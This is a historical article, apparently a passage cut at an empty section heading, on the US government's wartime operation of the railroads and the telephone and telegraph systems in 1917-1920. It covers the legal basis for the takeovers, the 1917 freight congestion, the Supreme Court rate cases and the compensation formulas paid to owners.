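# Federal operation of US railroads and telephone lines in World War I and their return to private owners

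## Railroads, telephones and their regulation before the takeovers

The United States government ran nearly all of the country's railroads from 28 December 1917 to 1 March 1920, and its Post Office ran the telephone and telegraph systems from August 1918 to the end of July 1919. Both were emergency measures of World War I, which the United States entered on 6 April 1917. Private companies owned the two industries before the war, kept legal title while the government ran them, and took them back afterwards, although several senior officials wanted the government to keep control of the lines and the railroad unions campaigned for it to buy the railroads outright.

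The correct name for the takeovers is "federal control," the term the U.S. Congress (1918) used in the Federal Control Act for the President's "possession, use, control, and operation" of the railroads. The act, which set the terms of the railroad takeover, provided for compensation to the owners and for the return of each company's property in substantially as good repair as before. It limited federal control to the war and at most twenty-one months after the President proclaimed the peace treaty ratified. Section 16 described the act as emergency legislation that did not prejudge any future policy on ownership. In a joint resolution of July 1918, Congress authorized the President, in time of war, to take possession and assume control of the telephone and telegraph systems, known together as the wires.

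Government ownership, by contrast, means that the state permanently buys the property. Supporters proposed it for both industries between 1918 and 1920, but Congress never enacted it. The word "nationalization" is used loosely for either arrangement, which causes confusion. EBSCO's *The Railway Control Act* states both that the law nationalized the railroads and that they remained under private ownership. Even the legal scholars Janson and Yoo (2013) call the telephone episode an experiment with "government ownership" in the subtitle of *The Wires Go to War*, though the Post Office never bought the telephone companies.

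### The railroads in 1916

The American rail network ran to about 260,000 miles, and 441 corporations owned it. Investors had put some $17.5 billion into it, more than half as loans, and one estimate of its actual worth was $16 billion. They had also built too much track. By late 1915, one sixth of the mileage belonged to companies in receivership, meaning that they were bankrupt and a court-appointed manager ran them for the benefit of creditors.

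The railroads could not set their rates freely. Congress had created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887 to stop railroads from favoring some shippers over others and overcharging the public, but the courts kept it weak for nearly twenty years. The economist Dixon (1922), in *Railroads and Government*, traces how Congress then strengthened it. In 1906 Congress let the ICC set maximum rates when a shipper complained, but the shipper still had to show that a rate already in force was unreasonable, and a small firm could fail before it won its case. In 1910 Congress made the railroad prove that a new rate was reasonable. The ICC could now suspend the rate before it took effect, first for 120 days and then for another six months, while it held hearings. If the ICC had issued no order against the rate by the end of those ten months, the rate took effect.

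The railroads began asking for general rate increases at once. In 1910 companies in the East and the West argued that rising costs, especially wages, denied them a fair return on their property. The ICC rejected both requests, reasoning that growing revenue and better management would cover the costs. Louis Brandeis, a lawyer representing the public, had attracted wide attention by estimating that "scientific management" could save the railroads a million dollars a day.

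In the Five Per Cent Case of 1914, the ICC conceded that the earnings of thirty-five large eastern and midwestern systems were lower than the public interest required. Even so, in July it granted only part of the increase they asked for and told them to economize. War broke out in Europe within weeks, and in October the ICC allowed most of the increase. Commissioner Judson Clements held that a railroad's need for money did not prove that a particular rate was reasonable. Commissioner Winthrop Daniels answered that "a living wage is as necessary for a railroad as for an individual." Daniels lost the argument in 1915, when the ICC refused many of the increases that the western railroads wanted. In the spring of 1917 the railroads applied for a 15 percent increase nationwide, and the ICC at first raised only certain eastern rates.

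The railroads were under financial strain in the years before the takeover, but they were still making money. Average receipts for carrying a ton of freight one mile fell from 0.754 cents in 1908 to 0.715 cents in 1916, while prices and wages rose. The average dividend, among stocks that paid one, fell from 8.07 percent to 6.75 percent over the same period. Operating income as a share of property investment fell from 5.68 percent in the year to June 1910 to 4.12 percent in the year to June 1914, but recovered to 6.17 percent in calendar 1916, the highest figure in the series Dixon prints. The companies also kept investing, spending about $4.6 billion between 1908 and 1916.

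Railroad men blamed the ICC's stinginess for the decline in their credit. Dixon put more weight on the ICC's power over rates than on any particular decision, because investors buying railroad bonds could no longer assume that a company could raise its charges when its costs rose. Scandals had also frightened investors. Daniels named the Rock Island and the Frisco as recent cases of financial mismanagement and said that others, such as the Alton, had been plundered earlier. Dixon's explanation is an inference about investors' thinking that cannot be proved or disproved from the figures, but it does account for the trouble continuing after the ICC began to grant increases. The effect on construction is easier to establish. The network needed larger terminals, more yard track, stronger bridges and heavier equipment in crowded districts where building was expensive. Railroads had traditionally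 built such things ahead of demand but were doing so less and less, and when the United States entered the war they had little slack for the traffic that choked the eastern lines in 1917.

Competing railroads could have gotten more out of their existing plant by sharing it, but federal law limited such cooperation. The act of 1887 forbade them to pool their freight or earnings, and the Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 threatened other joint arrangements. In 1910, when many railroads filed for higher rates almost simultaneously, the Taft administration obtained an injunction against twenty-four of them under the antitrust law, and they withdrew the rates. President Taft's own railroad bill of that year would have permitted traffic agreements between parallel lines, but Congress removed that provision. After 1910 the companies did cooperate in one respect, by pooling their statistics and lawyers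 for cases before the ICC.

The railroads also lost some control over labor costs. In the second half of 1916 the railroad unions, known as the brotherhoods, threatened to strike for a shorter day and better pay. President Woodrow Wilson headed off the strike by getting Congress to pass the Adamson Act in September, which made eight hours the standard working day for train crews. The railroads challenged the law, but the Supreme Court upheld it in *Wilson v. New* in 1917. By that spring, federal law set the train crews' standard day, the ICC capped what the companies could charge, and the antitrust laws limited how far they could combine.

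### The telephone and telegraph companies

The telephone industry was much healthier. Its largest firm, the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), owned the long-distance network and controlled a group of local companies. Together they made up the Bell System. Bell had held nearly every telephone in the country until its second fundamental patent expired in January 1894. Roughly 6,000 companies outside the Bell System, known as independents, started up in the years that followed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*. Many began in small towns and farming areas that Bell had ignored, and some then strung their own wires in cities Bell already served. Janson and Yoo report that by 1902 more than half of all cities with over 5,000 people had competing systems.

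Competition brought prices down. The number of telephones grew by 6 percent a year before 1894 and by 20 percent a year afterward. But a subscriber to one system could not call a subscriber to the other, and many businesses paid for two telephones. By 1907 Bell's share had fallen to about half and its finances were poor. The banker J. P. Morgan's interests took over the company and installed Theodore Vail as president. Vail wanted a single system that would let any subscriber call any other, and he began buying competitors or dividing territory with them. In 1909 AT&T also bought about 30 percent of Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, and Vail became president of both. Western Union's main rival was Postal Telegraph, a private firm despite its name.

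These purchases nearly led to an antitrust suit against AT&T. The company settled with a letter, now known as the Kingsbury Commitment, from its vice president Nathan Kingsbury to the Attorney General, dated 19 December 1913. AT&T agreed to sell its Western Union stock, to stop buying telephone companies that competed directly with it, and to let independents connect to its long-distance lines. In *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds* (1913), Wilson welcomed the company's willingness to adjust to "the conditions of competition."

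In *Interview with George Perkins, December 1913* (1913), the financier George Perkins, once a partner in the Morgan bank, argued that telephones could no more be competitive than the mails, and that the country had to choose between government ownership and one great system under federal supervision. He also noted that the terms for connecting independents to Bell's long-distance lines heavily favored Bell. An independent had to supply lines to Bell's standards, Bell employees would operate the whole long-distance circuit, and the caller paid ten cents on top of the normal charge. Broadband Breakfast adds that the offer covered only exchanges more than fifty miles apart. It also reports that the Justice Department loosened the ban on Bell's purchases of competitors in 1914 and again in 1917, when it let Bell buy a competitor if Bell sold an equal number of telephones to independents elsewhere.

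Historians disagree about how much the Commitment achieved, and many consider it ineffective. Janson and Yoo argue that it slowed consolidation more than its critics say, and they put much of the blame for Bell's return to monopoly on the consolidation that the Post Office ordered in 1918. Bell's share of the country's telephones rose from about half in 1907 to 64 percent in 1921, but federal control began and ended between those years, so the rise alone does not show which policy caused it.

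Telephone rates were mostly regulated by the states. From 1904 state legislatures passed laws under which utility commissions reviewed telephone rates, and some required companies to connect their lines. The ICC had authority over interstate service from 1910, but most calls stayed within one state. A lawyer whose article appears in *Selected Articles on Government Ownership of Telegraph and Telephone* (Judson 1914), a handbook for debaters, put the interstate share of the New York Telephone Company's traffic at less than 4 percent.

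### The campaign for a government telephone

Government ownership had serious support in the United States well before the war. Congress paid $30,000 for Samuel Morse's first telegraph line, which opened between Washington and Baltimore in 1844. That year the Whig leader Henry Clay wrote that the telegraph should be exclusively under government control. He feared that private owners would monopolize the news and profit from it in trade. An 1866 law gave the government the right to buy the telegraph lines at a price set by five appraisers. Janson and Yoo describe this as a five-year option that expired unused, but a 1912 legal journal article, which Judson reprints, treated the right as still in force.

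Britain took over its telegraphs in 1870, and the following year Postmaster General John Creswell proposed that the United States do the same. President Ulysses S. Grant supported the plan, partly because the government could run wires to places where private firms would not. Congress deadlocked between Creswell's plan and a rival one for a single private company with government privileges. Creswell tried twice more, and the president of Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, replied in *A Letter to the Postmaster-General* that the latest report's statements about the firm were "erroneous, unjust and personal." By the Post Office's own count, members of Congress had introduced more than seventy bills for a postal telegraph by 1914 and committees had reported favorably on the subject sixteen times, but Congress had passed none of the bills.

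Foreign examples then revived the idea of public ownership and extended it to telephones. The Canadian province of Manitoba bought its telephone system in 1907. Britain followed in 1911 and soon cut rates, which made a strong impression on Americans. By 1913 the United States was the only major country whose telephones were not publicly owned. In 1912 Taft's Postmaster General, Frank Hitchcock, called for a government telegraph. Taft publicly disagreed. He saw no evidence that the government would run it better or more cheaply, and he disliked the thought of so many more public employees.

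Wilson's Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, went further than Hitchcock. In December 1913 he told Congress that the telegraph was by nature a monopoly, that only the government could run it unselfishly, and that every argument for government ownership of the telegraph applied equally to telephones. Later that month Representative David Lewis, a Maryland Democrat, introduced a resolution to have committees take up a bill to "postalize" the telephone network, which meant placing the wires permanently under the Post Office. Lewis's supporting argument filled thirty-five pages of the *Congressional Record*. Burleson followed in January 1914 with a report of nearly 150 pages.

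Judson sets out the arguments for and against government ownership of the telephones. Supporters said that the Post Office already had buildings and staff in every town, could borrow at lower interest than a company, and did not have to make a profit, so it could serve poor and remote districts. They also called private control of the wires a menace in case of war. Opponents replied that post offices were unsuitable for telephone exchanges, that a huge force of government employees could swing a close election, and that officials would hesitate to replace working equipment with something better. The last point had some substance, since AT&T said it had discarded more than $8.5 million of practically new plant in New York City, nearly all of it between 1883 and 1902, because improvements had made it obsolete. It was also doubtful whether Congress's constitutional power to regulate interstate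 commerce let it buy and run local exchanges, though a wartime takeover could rest on the war power instead.

Vail's alternative to government ownership was a private monopoly under public regulation, not free competition. AT&T had dropped its opposition to rate regulation by the time of its annual report for 1907. American Heritage's *The Business of America* (2025) quotes Vail's reply to the postalization campaign in the report for 1913: "all monopolies should be regulated. Government ownership would be an unregulated monopoly." AT&T could also cite its record. By its own figures, the eleven largest American cities had 10.4 telephones per hundred people at the start of 1913, compared with 3.2 in thirty-three large European cities, most of which had government service. AT&T chose this comparison, which leaves out differences in income and in what people paid, but the gap is large.

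Burleson and Vail agreed that the telephone should be a monopoly but disagreed about who should own it. Wilson leaned towards Vail's side. In a book reissued in 1913, he had written that regulation was in most cases better than government ownership, and the Kingsbury settlement gave him another reason to leave the matter alone. Janson and Yoo find that Burleson kept recommending government ownership every year, while putting some of his effort into the smaller goal of government ownership of the telephones in Alaska, Hawaii and Puerto Rico. In January and February 1917, weeks before the declaration of war, a House committee held hearings on whether the federal government should take over the telephone system of a single city, Washington.

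## How the government took control of the railroads and the wires

The railroads first tried to organize themselves for the war. On 11 April 1917, five days after the United States declared war, nearly 700 railroad executives met in Washington and signed a pledge to run their lines as "a continental railway system" until the war ended (reprinted in Dixon). The Council of National Defense, six cabinet officers whom Congress had told to coordinate industry, had requested the pledge. A committee of five senior executives took charge under Fairfax Harrison, president of the Southern Railway, and became known as the Railroads' War Board.

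The War Board could issue orders, but only the pledge obliged railroads to obey them. The government had stronger powers but barely used them. A law of May 1917 let the ICC make rules for sharing out freight cars, and another in August let the President decide which freight should move first. The ICC held its power in reserve. Robert Lovett, the Union Pacific executive who administered the priorities, had issued only two orders by the middle of November. One dealt with soft coal for the Lake Erie ports, and the other reserved open-top cars for certain goods.

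### The traffic jam of 1917

The voluntary plan worked fairly well for several months. Between May and September the War Board cut passenger service by the equivalent of about 25 million train-miles a year, to free track and locomotives for freight. It sent empty boxcars where shippers needed them, regardless of which company owned them, and persuaded shippers to load cars to 10 percent above their marked capacity. Within thirty days of the government's first order, the railroads had delivered more than 12,000 carloads of building materials to sixteen new army camps. By December they had carried almost 1.9 million troops. According to the magazine Financial History (2024), the number of cars stuck at East Coast ports had fallen to 60,000 by July, and the shortage of empty cars had shrunk to 33,000.

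The jam then returned. By early November more than 180,000 loaded cars stood at the ports, and the shortage of empty cars had passed 148,000. Exporters were sending food and munitions to the usual Atlantic ports, and nobody was spreading the freight among other ports or matching the trains to the ships. Cars that arrived before their ships had to wait, still loaded, so mines and factories inland could not use them. Shippers who feared a shortage began to hold on to empty cars, which made the shortage worse. Some loaded ships could not sail because the coal they needed was caught in the same jam.

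Other troubles made the jam harder to clear. The railroads had kept locomotives in service too long without proper repairs. The Army and Navy had taken many coastal ships, whose cargo now had to go by rail. The winter was exceptionally severe and for a time blocked the terminals at the ports. Dixon stresses that the congestion was an eastern problem, with none west of Chicago.

The government also made matters worse with its own shipping tags. When the Army mobilized on the Mexican border in 1916, the railroads put placards on carloads of government property so that those cars would go first, and the system worked well. In 1917, almost any official could get a priority tag, and many used them so freely that the railroads could no longer rely on the tags to decide which cars to move first. Dixon reports that at times more than 80 percent of the freight on the rails moved under priority orders.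 Railway Age's *The Great Railroad War*, a review of a book by the historian Rudolph Daniels, puts the share at up to 85 percent in some regions.

The War Board was poorly placed to clear the jam, because each railroad still had its own customers and earnings. It made sense for a crowded line to send some of its freight over a rival with room to spare, but the crowded line would then lose the revenue, and the law of 1887 forbade the two companies to share it. The War Board asked the Attorney General to promise not to prosecute railroads for pooling. He replied that he would uphold the law while it remained in force. The Justice Department even inquired during 1917 into how far the railroads' agreements went.

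On 24 November the War Board ordered the eastern railroads to pool all their facilities and operate as a unit, regardless of ownership. Dixon finds it "amazing" that this took more than seven months, and he treats the delay as proof that private managers could not truly cooperate for war purposes. His own account also suggests that the antitrust and pooling laws contributed to the delay, since Congress could have suspended them at any time in those months but did not.

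About a week later the ICC sent Congress a special report. It advised that voluntary measures would never be enough and offered two options. Congress could suspend most of the antitrust laws and help the railroads run as one organization, or the government could take possession of the whole system. Commissioner McChord thought that "the strong arm of governmental authority" was essential. Wilson already had the legal power to take possession of the railroads without waiting for Congress.

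### The railroad takeover

The President's power to take over the railroads came from a clause in the Army Appropriations Act of 29 August 1916, which Congress passed while the country was still at peace. In time of war, the clause let him take over any transportation system through the Secretary of War and use it for troops and military supplies, excluding other traffic if necessary, or "for such other purposes connected with the emergency as may be needful or desirable." The last phrase was broad enough to cover ordinary freight and passengers.

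Wilson (1917) quoted the clause in his proclamation of 26 December, which took effect at noon on 28 December. Newton Baker, the Secretary of War, formally took possession. William G. McAdoo, the Secretary of the Treasury and Wilson's son-in-law, became Director General of Railroads. The proclamation covered the railroads, their terminals, warehouses and sleeping cars, the shipping lines they owned or controlled, and the telegraph and telephone lines they used in their work. It left out streetcars and most electric lines between towns.

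Very little changed at noon on the 28th. Company directors, officers and employees stayed in their jobs and carried on business in their companies' names. Existing laws and the orders of the ICC and the state commissions stayed in force unless McAdoo, whose orders had "paramount authority," overrode them.

Wilson (1917) praised the railroad executives in *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems*, a statement issued with the proclamation, and said that they had done all they could. He argued mainly that running the railroads as one system would move earnings from some companies to others, and that the War Board had no authority to make up the losses. Several railroads had already suffered by obeying the board. Wilson also wanted to keep the railroads' borrowing from interfering with the government's own, which was one reason he put the Secretary of the Treasury in charge.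 He added that the United States was the only great government in the war that had not already taken such control.

Dixon concluded that the takeover of the railroads was inevitable and wise. He thought the railroads might have handled the traffic on their own if Congress had let them cooperate, but he found the financial reasons for the takeover more persuasive. The railroads needed new equipment at a time when investors were being urged to put their savings into war bonds. The companies had no prior claim on steel, and locomotives were going abroad for the war. Railroad workers wanted raises to match those in other industries, and only the government seemed able to pay enough to prevent strikes.

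The Railway Age review reports that at the end of 1917 the War Board and railroad managers in general appealed to the government to run the railroads as one large system. Janson and Yoo also find that the industry supported the takeover, as did the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. This suggests that the owners were willing, though their alternative to federal control was a law that punished them for cooperating with each other.

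World War II is the best evidence that private operation could have worked. The railroads stayed in private hands in that war. The Railway Age reviewer, who spent four decades in railroad public relations, notes that they moved more troops and supplies than in World War I, with fewer cars and locomotives and less congestion. But the comparison is not quite fair to Wilson, because the law had let the ICC approve pooling since 1920. The military case for doing something drastic in December 1917 was very strong because food, coal and munitions were not reaching the ships. The case for seizing the railroads rather than changing the law was weaker and rested mostly on the need for money and labor peace.

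On 4 January 1918, Wilson asked a joint session of Congress for legislation and $500 million, according to the newspaper report *President Outlines Views in Address*. The Federal Control Act, which set the detailed terms, became law on 21 March, nearly three months after the seizure. It specified how the government would pay the owners and allowed the President to set new rates. According to Financial History, it also suspended the antitrust and pooling laws. This gave the Railroad Administration the freedom that the War Board had lacked.

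The act's twenty-one months were to begin with the peace treaty, not the armistice. In December 1918 Wilson expected federal control to expire in January 1921. But the Senate had still not approved the Treaty of Versailles when the railroads went back to their owners on 1 March 1920, so the twenty-one months had not begun.

The President could also end control sooner by returning all the railroads at any time or, until 1 July 1918, by releasing any line that the government did not need. On 29 June the government released 2,161 short lines, including many small industrial, switching and terminal railroads. It later took a few back. After 1 July the President needed the owners' agreement to release an individual railroad.

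### The resolution on the wires

The railroad takeover encouraged people who wanted the government to run the telephones and telegraphs. They argued that it made no sense to run the railroads publicly and leave the wires in private hands. In January 1918 Representative James Aswell, a Louisiana Democrat, introduced a resolution for the government to operate the telephone system permanently, but it died in committee. In March Burleson sent the Senate a scathing account of telephone service in Washington, and ten days later a House committee approved a bill to take over that city's system. Like Aswell's resolution, the bill did not depend on the war.

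A labor dispute then gave supporters of government control an argument that worked. The Commercial Telegraphers' Union was trying to organize workers at Western Union. It called a strike for 9 April 1918 but postponed it so that the War Labor Board, a federal body that handled wartime disputes, could arbitrate. Arbitration failed, and the union called another strike for 8 July. On 27 June Aswell introduced a new resolution, this time limited to the war.

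The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce held its hearing on 2 July. The only witnesses were Baker, Burleson and Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels, all known supporters of permanent government control. The Federal Communications Commission's *Report on Control of Telephone Communications* (1937) reprints much of their testimony, which did little to show that the country faced an emergency.

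Baker stressed that the lines had to keep working in wartime. But when Representative John Esch asked whether the takeover was a military necessity, Baker said he did not think it was "at this minute." It might become one the next minute, he said, and the President ought to have the power ready. He compared the resolution to the 1916 clause on the railroads.

Daniels argued that the government needed a monopoly of communications to keep its messages secret and make sure they got through. The Navy had controlled radio since the war began. Daniels called the resolution a war necessity but would not say "pure and simple," because he hoped the policy would be permanent. Asked how long government control should continue, he answered that "it ought to last forever."

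Burleson told the committee that nobody should use the war to impose a pet policy, and that his long-held views on government ownership did not determine his opinion of this resolution. He said the President might never need the power. But he predicted that the wires would probably never go back to private control if the government ran them as well as it ran the mails.

Burleson's main evidence for the secrecy argument came from France. General John Pershing, the American commander there, had insisted that soldiers handle the troops' mail because he would not tell anyone outside the military where units were going. Representative Montague pointed out that Pershing had refused to trust Post Office employees, so it was hard to see why putting the Post Office in charge of the telephones would make them secure. Montague asked whether Burleson meant to have the military operate the wires. Burleson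 said he was not prepared to say what would happen.

The Senate Committee on Interstate Commerce heard only Newcomb Carlton, the president of Western Union, on 9 July. Carlton saw no need to take the telegraphs and even less need to take the telephones. But he had said publicly that he would rather have a government takeover than give in to the union.

No one from AT&T testified at either hearing. Kingsbury later said that he tried to get into both and was turned away. According to company legend, Vail told Wilson early in 1918 that since Wilson had taken the railroads, he might as well take the telephones too. When the Federal Communications Commission's staff investigated in the 1930s, they found no record that AT&T took a definite position for or against the resolution.

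Burleson made a more alarming case in a letter to the House committee's chairman, Thetus Sims, on 28 June, warning of spies and of the "paralysis of a large part of the system." During the House debate, Representative Martin Madden, an Illinois Republican, objected that the President had not explicitly asked for the power, but conceded that every member would vote to grant it if Wilson said he needed it to fight the war. Supporters then produced a letter in which Wilson endorsed Burleson's arguments, and the House passed the resolution by 222 votes to 4.

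The vote shows how willing Congress was to trust the President in wartime, but supporters described the power as a precaution. Sims told the House that the President wanted the authority to use "if the emergency arose." Aswell denied any intention of making government ownership permanent. Wilson promised to use the power only if the telegraph workers went on strike. The Senate passed the resolution after a bitter debate, and Wilson signed it on 16 July.

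The resolution let the President take over any telephone, telegraph, cable or radio system "whenever he shall deem it necessary for the national security or defense." It promised the owners just compensation. Control had to end no later than the proclamation that ratifications of the peace treaty had been exchanged, without the twenty-one-month grace period allowed for the railroads. Unlike the railroad legislation, the resolution passed before Wilson used the power it approved, but Congress never followed it with a detailed law on how the government should run the wires.

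### From precaution to possession

Wilson used the power six days later. His proclamation of 22 July put all telephone and telegraph systems under Burleson from midnight on 31 July. He cited no specific emergency, repeating only that the step was necessary for national security and defense. The telegraph union had called off its planned strike by 8 July at the request of the Secretary of Labor, more than a week before the resolution became law.

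The strike threat is the best military argument for the takeover. The union had called two strikes in three months, and Western Union had not given way. The railroads also depended heavily on the telegraph. But these points applied mainly to the telegraph companies, and Wilson's railroad proclamation had already covered the telegraph lines that the railroads used. The economist Douglas Galbi concludes in *government takeover of all telephone systems*, a note on his blog Purple Motes, that no specific wartime need clearly justified taking over every telephone company in the country.

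The secrecy argument looks weaker still in light of Burleson's order of 1 August. He told all the companies' officers, operators and employees to stay in their jobs and report to the same superiors, so any spy already working at a switchboard would have remained there. On 29 October, nearly three months into federal control, Congress did pass a law against wiretapping and disclosing messages. Burleson (1918), in *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*, a statement he drafted in the President's voice, doubted that such protections could work under private ownership, especially for messages within a single state. That was a reason for better federal law, and perhaps for closer supervision, but hardly for taking possession of thousands of local telephone companies.

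The armed forces also had evidence that they could rely on private telephones. In May 1916 the Navy successfully tested AT&T's network for three days, using it for all communication among its bases and ships. Captain David Todd, a senior naval officer, thought the case for controlling radio did not extend to the wires, which suffered less from interference and belonged to more cooperative companies.

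The telephone system in July 1918 had no problem comparable to the 180,000 loaded railroad cars at the ports. Baker admitted that the takeover was not yet a military necessity. The war seems to have been more an opportunity to take the telephones than the reason for doing so, though Wilson may have sincerely believed that another strike was coming.

The seizure of the ocean cables increased these suspicions. Wilson signed a proclamation taking over the cables on 2 November 1918, after Germany had asked for an armistice. Burleson did not issue his order taking control until 18 November, a week after the fighting ended. Janson and Yoo report that the apparent delay led critics to accuse the administration of wanting permanent control of communications.

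Wilson signed before the armistice and the country was still legally at war, so the dates do not prove the accusation. But a military reason for the seizure is hard to find. Daniels had told the House committee in July that the Navy was already censoring the cables under the President's orders, so the government could watch for dangerous messages without running the companies. In his cable order, Burleson also reused the language of his August order on the telephones and telegraphs, in which he had declared the goal of unifying them into a national system. On the same day he ordered all the telegraph companies to operate as one. Eleven days later, in the statement he drafted for Wilson, he urged Congress to keep the telephones and telegraphs and arrange to buy them.

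### The Supreme Court cases

The main legal challenges came from the states and concerned rates. Both the Railroad Administration and the Post Office had raised charges for service within a single state, which state commissions had controlled before the war. The U.S. Supreme Court heard the cases in May 1919 and decided them on 2 June, more than six months after the armistice.

*Northern Pacific Railway Company et al. v. State of North Dakota* (1919) began when North Dakota's highest court ordered the Director General to stop charging the federal rates within the state and return to the lower rates on file with the state commission. Both sides accepted that Congress could override the state, but they disagreed about whether it had done so in the Federal Control Act.

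North Dakota relied on the wording of two sections. Section 10 let the President "initiate" rates, which the state argued meant only proposing them for a commission's approval, as railroad companies had always done. Section 15 preserved the states' "lawful police regulations," and earlier Supreme Court decisions had treated railroad regulation as part of the police power. Thirty-seven states and the national association of state commissioners supported a brief in the case.

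The Court rejected both arguments. It held that the act gave the federal government complete possession and control of the railroads. Because Congress had acted under the war power, which overrides state authority, and had used clear language, the Court saw no reason to presume that the states kept their earlier control of local rates. It held that the power in section 10 covered rates both within and between states, and that the general words of section 15 did not take that power away. However, it confirmed that a state court could examine whether a federal official had acted illegally, even though the state could not sue the United States itself.

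In *Dakota Central Telephone Company v. South Dakota* (1919), the Court upheld federal control of the telephones by 8 votes to 1. Burleson had raised telephone rates after the fighting stopped, which made the question harder, and state courts in eleven states had blocked some of his increases. The Court held that the July 1918 resolution was within Congress's war power and that the new rates were valid. The resolution preserved the states' police regulations in much the same words as the railroad act, but the Court ruled that this did not let South Dakota control its local rates. The Court decided a companion case about telegraph rates in Illinois, *Burleson v. Dempcy* (1919), on the same day.

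The Court ruled that the takeover of the telephones was legal. It did not review whether the country had needed to take them, because the resolution left that judgment to the President, so the ruling is not evidence that the military case was good.

AT&T helped the government win the Supreme Court case. The Federal Communications Commission found that the company's general counsel directed the case and that its general solicitor, on loan to the Post Office, prepared the arguments. Both stayed in the background while government lawyers presented the case. AT&T had good reason to help, since it had been seeking the same rate increases state by state before the takeover.

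## What the owners were promised and paid

Federal control worked much like a compulsory lease. The government collected the revenue of the railroads and telephone lines and paid the owners a yearly rent. The owners could not refuse, but the Constitution entitled them to just compensation, and most of the large companies signed contracts setting the amount. Dixon describes the railroad contract as "in the nature of a lease."

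### The standard return

For the railroads, the U.S. Congress set the rent by formula in the Federal Control Act. Each company could receive up to its average yearly operating income over the three years ending 30 June 1917, known as the test period. The contracts called this amount the standard return:

Standard return = (income in year 1 + income in year 2 + income in year 3) ÷ 3

Operating income meant revenue minus operating expenses and taxes, adjusted for the rents that railroads paid one another for cars and shared facilities. This was income before interest, so a company had to pay its bondholders out of the standard return before its stockholders got anything. The ICC worked out the figure from the company's own reports, and its certificate was final.

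Suppose a railroad earned $10 million, $12 million and $14 million in the three test years. The government owed it the average, $12 million, for each year of federal operation. If the line brought in only $7 million after expenses, the Treasury paid the other $5 million. If it brought in $15 million, the owners received $12 million and the government kept $3 million. The rent did not change with traffic, wages, freight rates or inflation.

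The rent for all the railroads came to about $945 million a year, and many people denounced it as far too generous. They had some reason to, since the test period included 1916, when the railroads earned more than ever before. But it also included 1915, when they earned about $300 million less. Dixon points out that Britain guaranteed its railways their income in the last full year before the government took control, and that the same rule would have given the American companies almost the same amount. He concludes that the bargain was fair to both sides.

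Even if the total compensation was fair, the formula could favor a railroad whose earnings had been unusually high in the test period and hurt one whose investments had not yet paid off. The Southern Railway refused to sign a contract. It had carried out a thorough program of improvements that did not show up in its test-period earnings. The improvements paid off during federal control, when the Southern was one of the few railroads that consistently earned the standard return, but anything it earned above that amount belonged to the government.

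Congress let the President agree to a different amount if a railroad had spent much of the test period in receivership, or if its income did not yet reflect recent improvements. A company that rejected the government's terms could draw up to 90 percent of its estimated compensation and take its claim to three referees appointed by the ICC. If that failed, either side could go to the Court of Claims, the federal court for money claims against the government. By the end of federal control, 161 railroads that took in at least $1 million a year had signed contracts worth $812.5 million annually. Another 57 large railroads and terminal companies had not signed.

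The negotiations lasted most of 1918, and the final draft of the contract appeared in late October, ten months after the takeover and about three weeks before the armistice. The railroads pressed hardest for the right to sue after the war over business that the government had diverted to other lines. McAdoo refused, on the Solicitor General's advice that Congress had meant the rent to cover such losses. Under the contract, reprinted in the United States Railroad Administration's *Bulletin No. 4 (Revised)* (1919), each company had to accept its rent as full settlement of any claim for diverted traffic.

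The short lines that the government released in June 1918 got a different offer. These small railroads depended on their larger neighbors for traffic and feared losing it under federal management. The Railroad Administration offered them a fair share of cars and of the revenue from joint shipments, plus partial payment for competitive traffic it had sent elsewhere. Only 134 of about 800 had signed by the end of 1919, because most of the others doubted they could enforce the contract against the government. Referees later decided that the government also owed the short lines compensation for the six months before it released them.

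### Upkeep

The government had to return each railroad in good condition, but it could save money by neglecting repairs, so upkeep had to be measured. However, nobody surveyed the tracks or took an inventory of supplies at the takeover, so there was no physical record to compare with the railroad's later condition.

The contract measured upkeep mainly by spending. Each year the government had to spend as much on maintenance as the company had averaged during the test period, adjusted for changes in wages, prices, the amount of property and how heavily trains used it. If a railroad had spent $4 million a year and costs had since risen by half, the government would have to spend $6 million.

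But the same clause also required, as nearly as practicable, the same "amount, character, and durability" of physical repair. The railroads argued that this entitled them to a comparison of the physical work done. Wartime crews were inexperienced and no longer worked for piece rates, so they accomplished less in a day, and adjusting only for higher wages would leave some of the work undone. The government replied that the contract required a comparison of accounts. In August 1921 the ICC sided with the government in a ruling on the six months after the return, when many railroads still had a federal guarantee. It reasoned that the parties would have mentioned the efficiency of labor in the contract if they had meant to include it, and that physical comparisons would lead to endless arguments.

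The owners did have grounds for complaint. Dixon reports that unprejudiced experts generally agreed that the government had fallen behind on maintaining ties, rails and ballast, and he adds that it maintained the locomotives well but not the cars. Hines, who succeeded McAdoo as Director General, believed that the government had done more maintenance than it owed on some railroads, enough to make up for neglect on the others. But under Hines, operating losses in 1919 led the Railroad Administration to cut maintenance as far as it could. The companies' claims were on course to reach $700 million to $800 million. The companies seem to have inflated these claims for bargaining, since by mid-July 1921 they had settled $226 million of them for $68 million in cash.

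### Improvements the owners had not chosen

The government paid for ordinary repairs, but the owners usually paid for lasting improvements. The President could order a railroad to build track or terminals or to acquire cars and locomotives, and he could lend it the money at interest. The company kept the improvement and received extra rent on its cost for as long as federal control lasted. The government paid only when it built something purely for the war.

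A company that had not wanted an improvement could claim a loss, but the contract made this difficult. The company generally had to object within sixty days of receiving notice, and it could not argue that the work would have cost less in peacetime. The government could also answer that good management would have made the same improvement anyway, so the company had lost nothing.

New equipment caused what Dixon calls the most bitter and persistent controversy of federal operation. The Railroad Administration bought 100,000 freight cars and about 2,000 locomotives for $381 million and divided them among the railroads. Some companies said they needed no equipment or could not use the types assigned to them, and they wanted the government to absorb the wartime increase in price. The contract barred the Director General from buying more for a railroad than its own traffic required, but it left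 that judgment to him. Once he had bought a locomotive at one company's expense, he could run it on another company's line. The owners gave in only when the government offered to finance the purchases temporarily. They paid $71 million in cash, and the government took notes for the other $310 million, payable in yearly installments for up to fifteen years.

The government could also recover money by deducting it from a company's rent. Under the contract, this was a last resort. The government had to leave the company enough to pay its taxes and interest, and the Director General promised not to interrupt normal dividends unnecessarily.

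### The revolving fund

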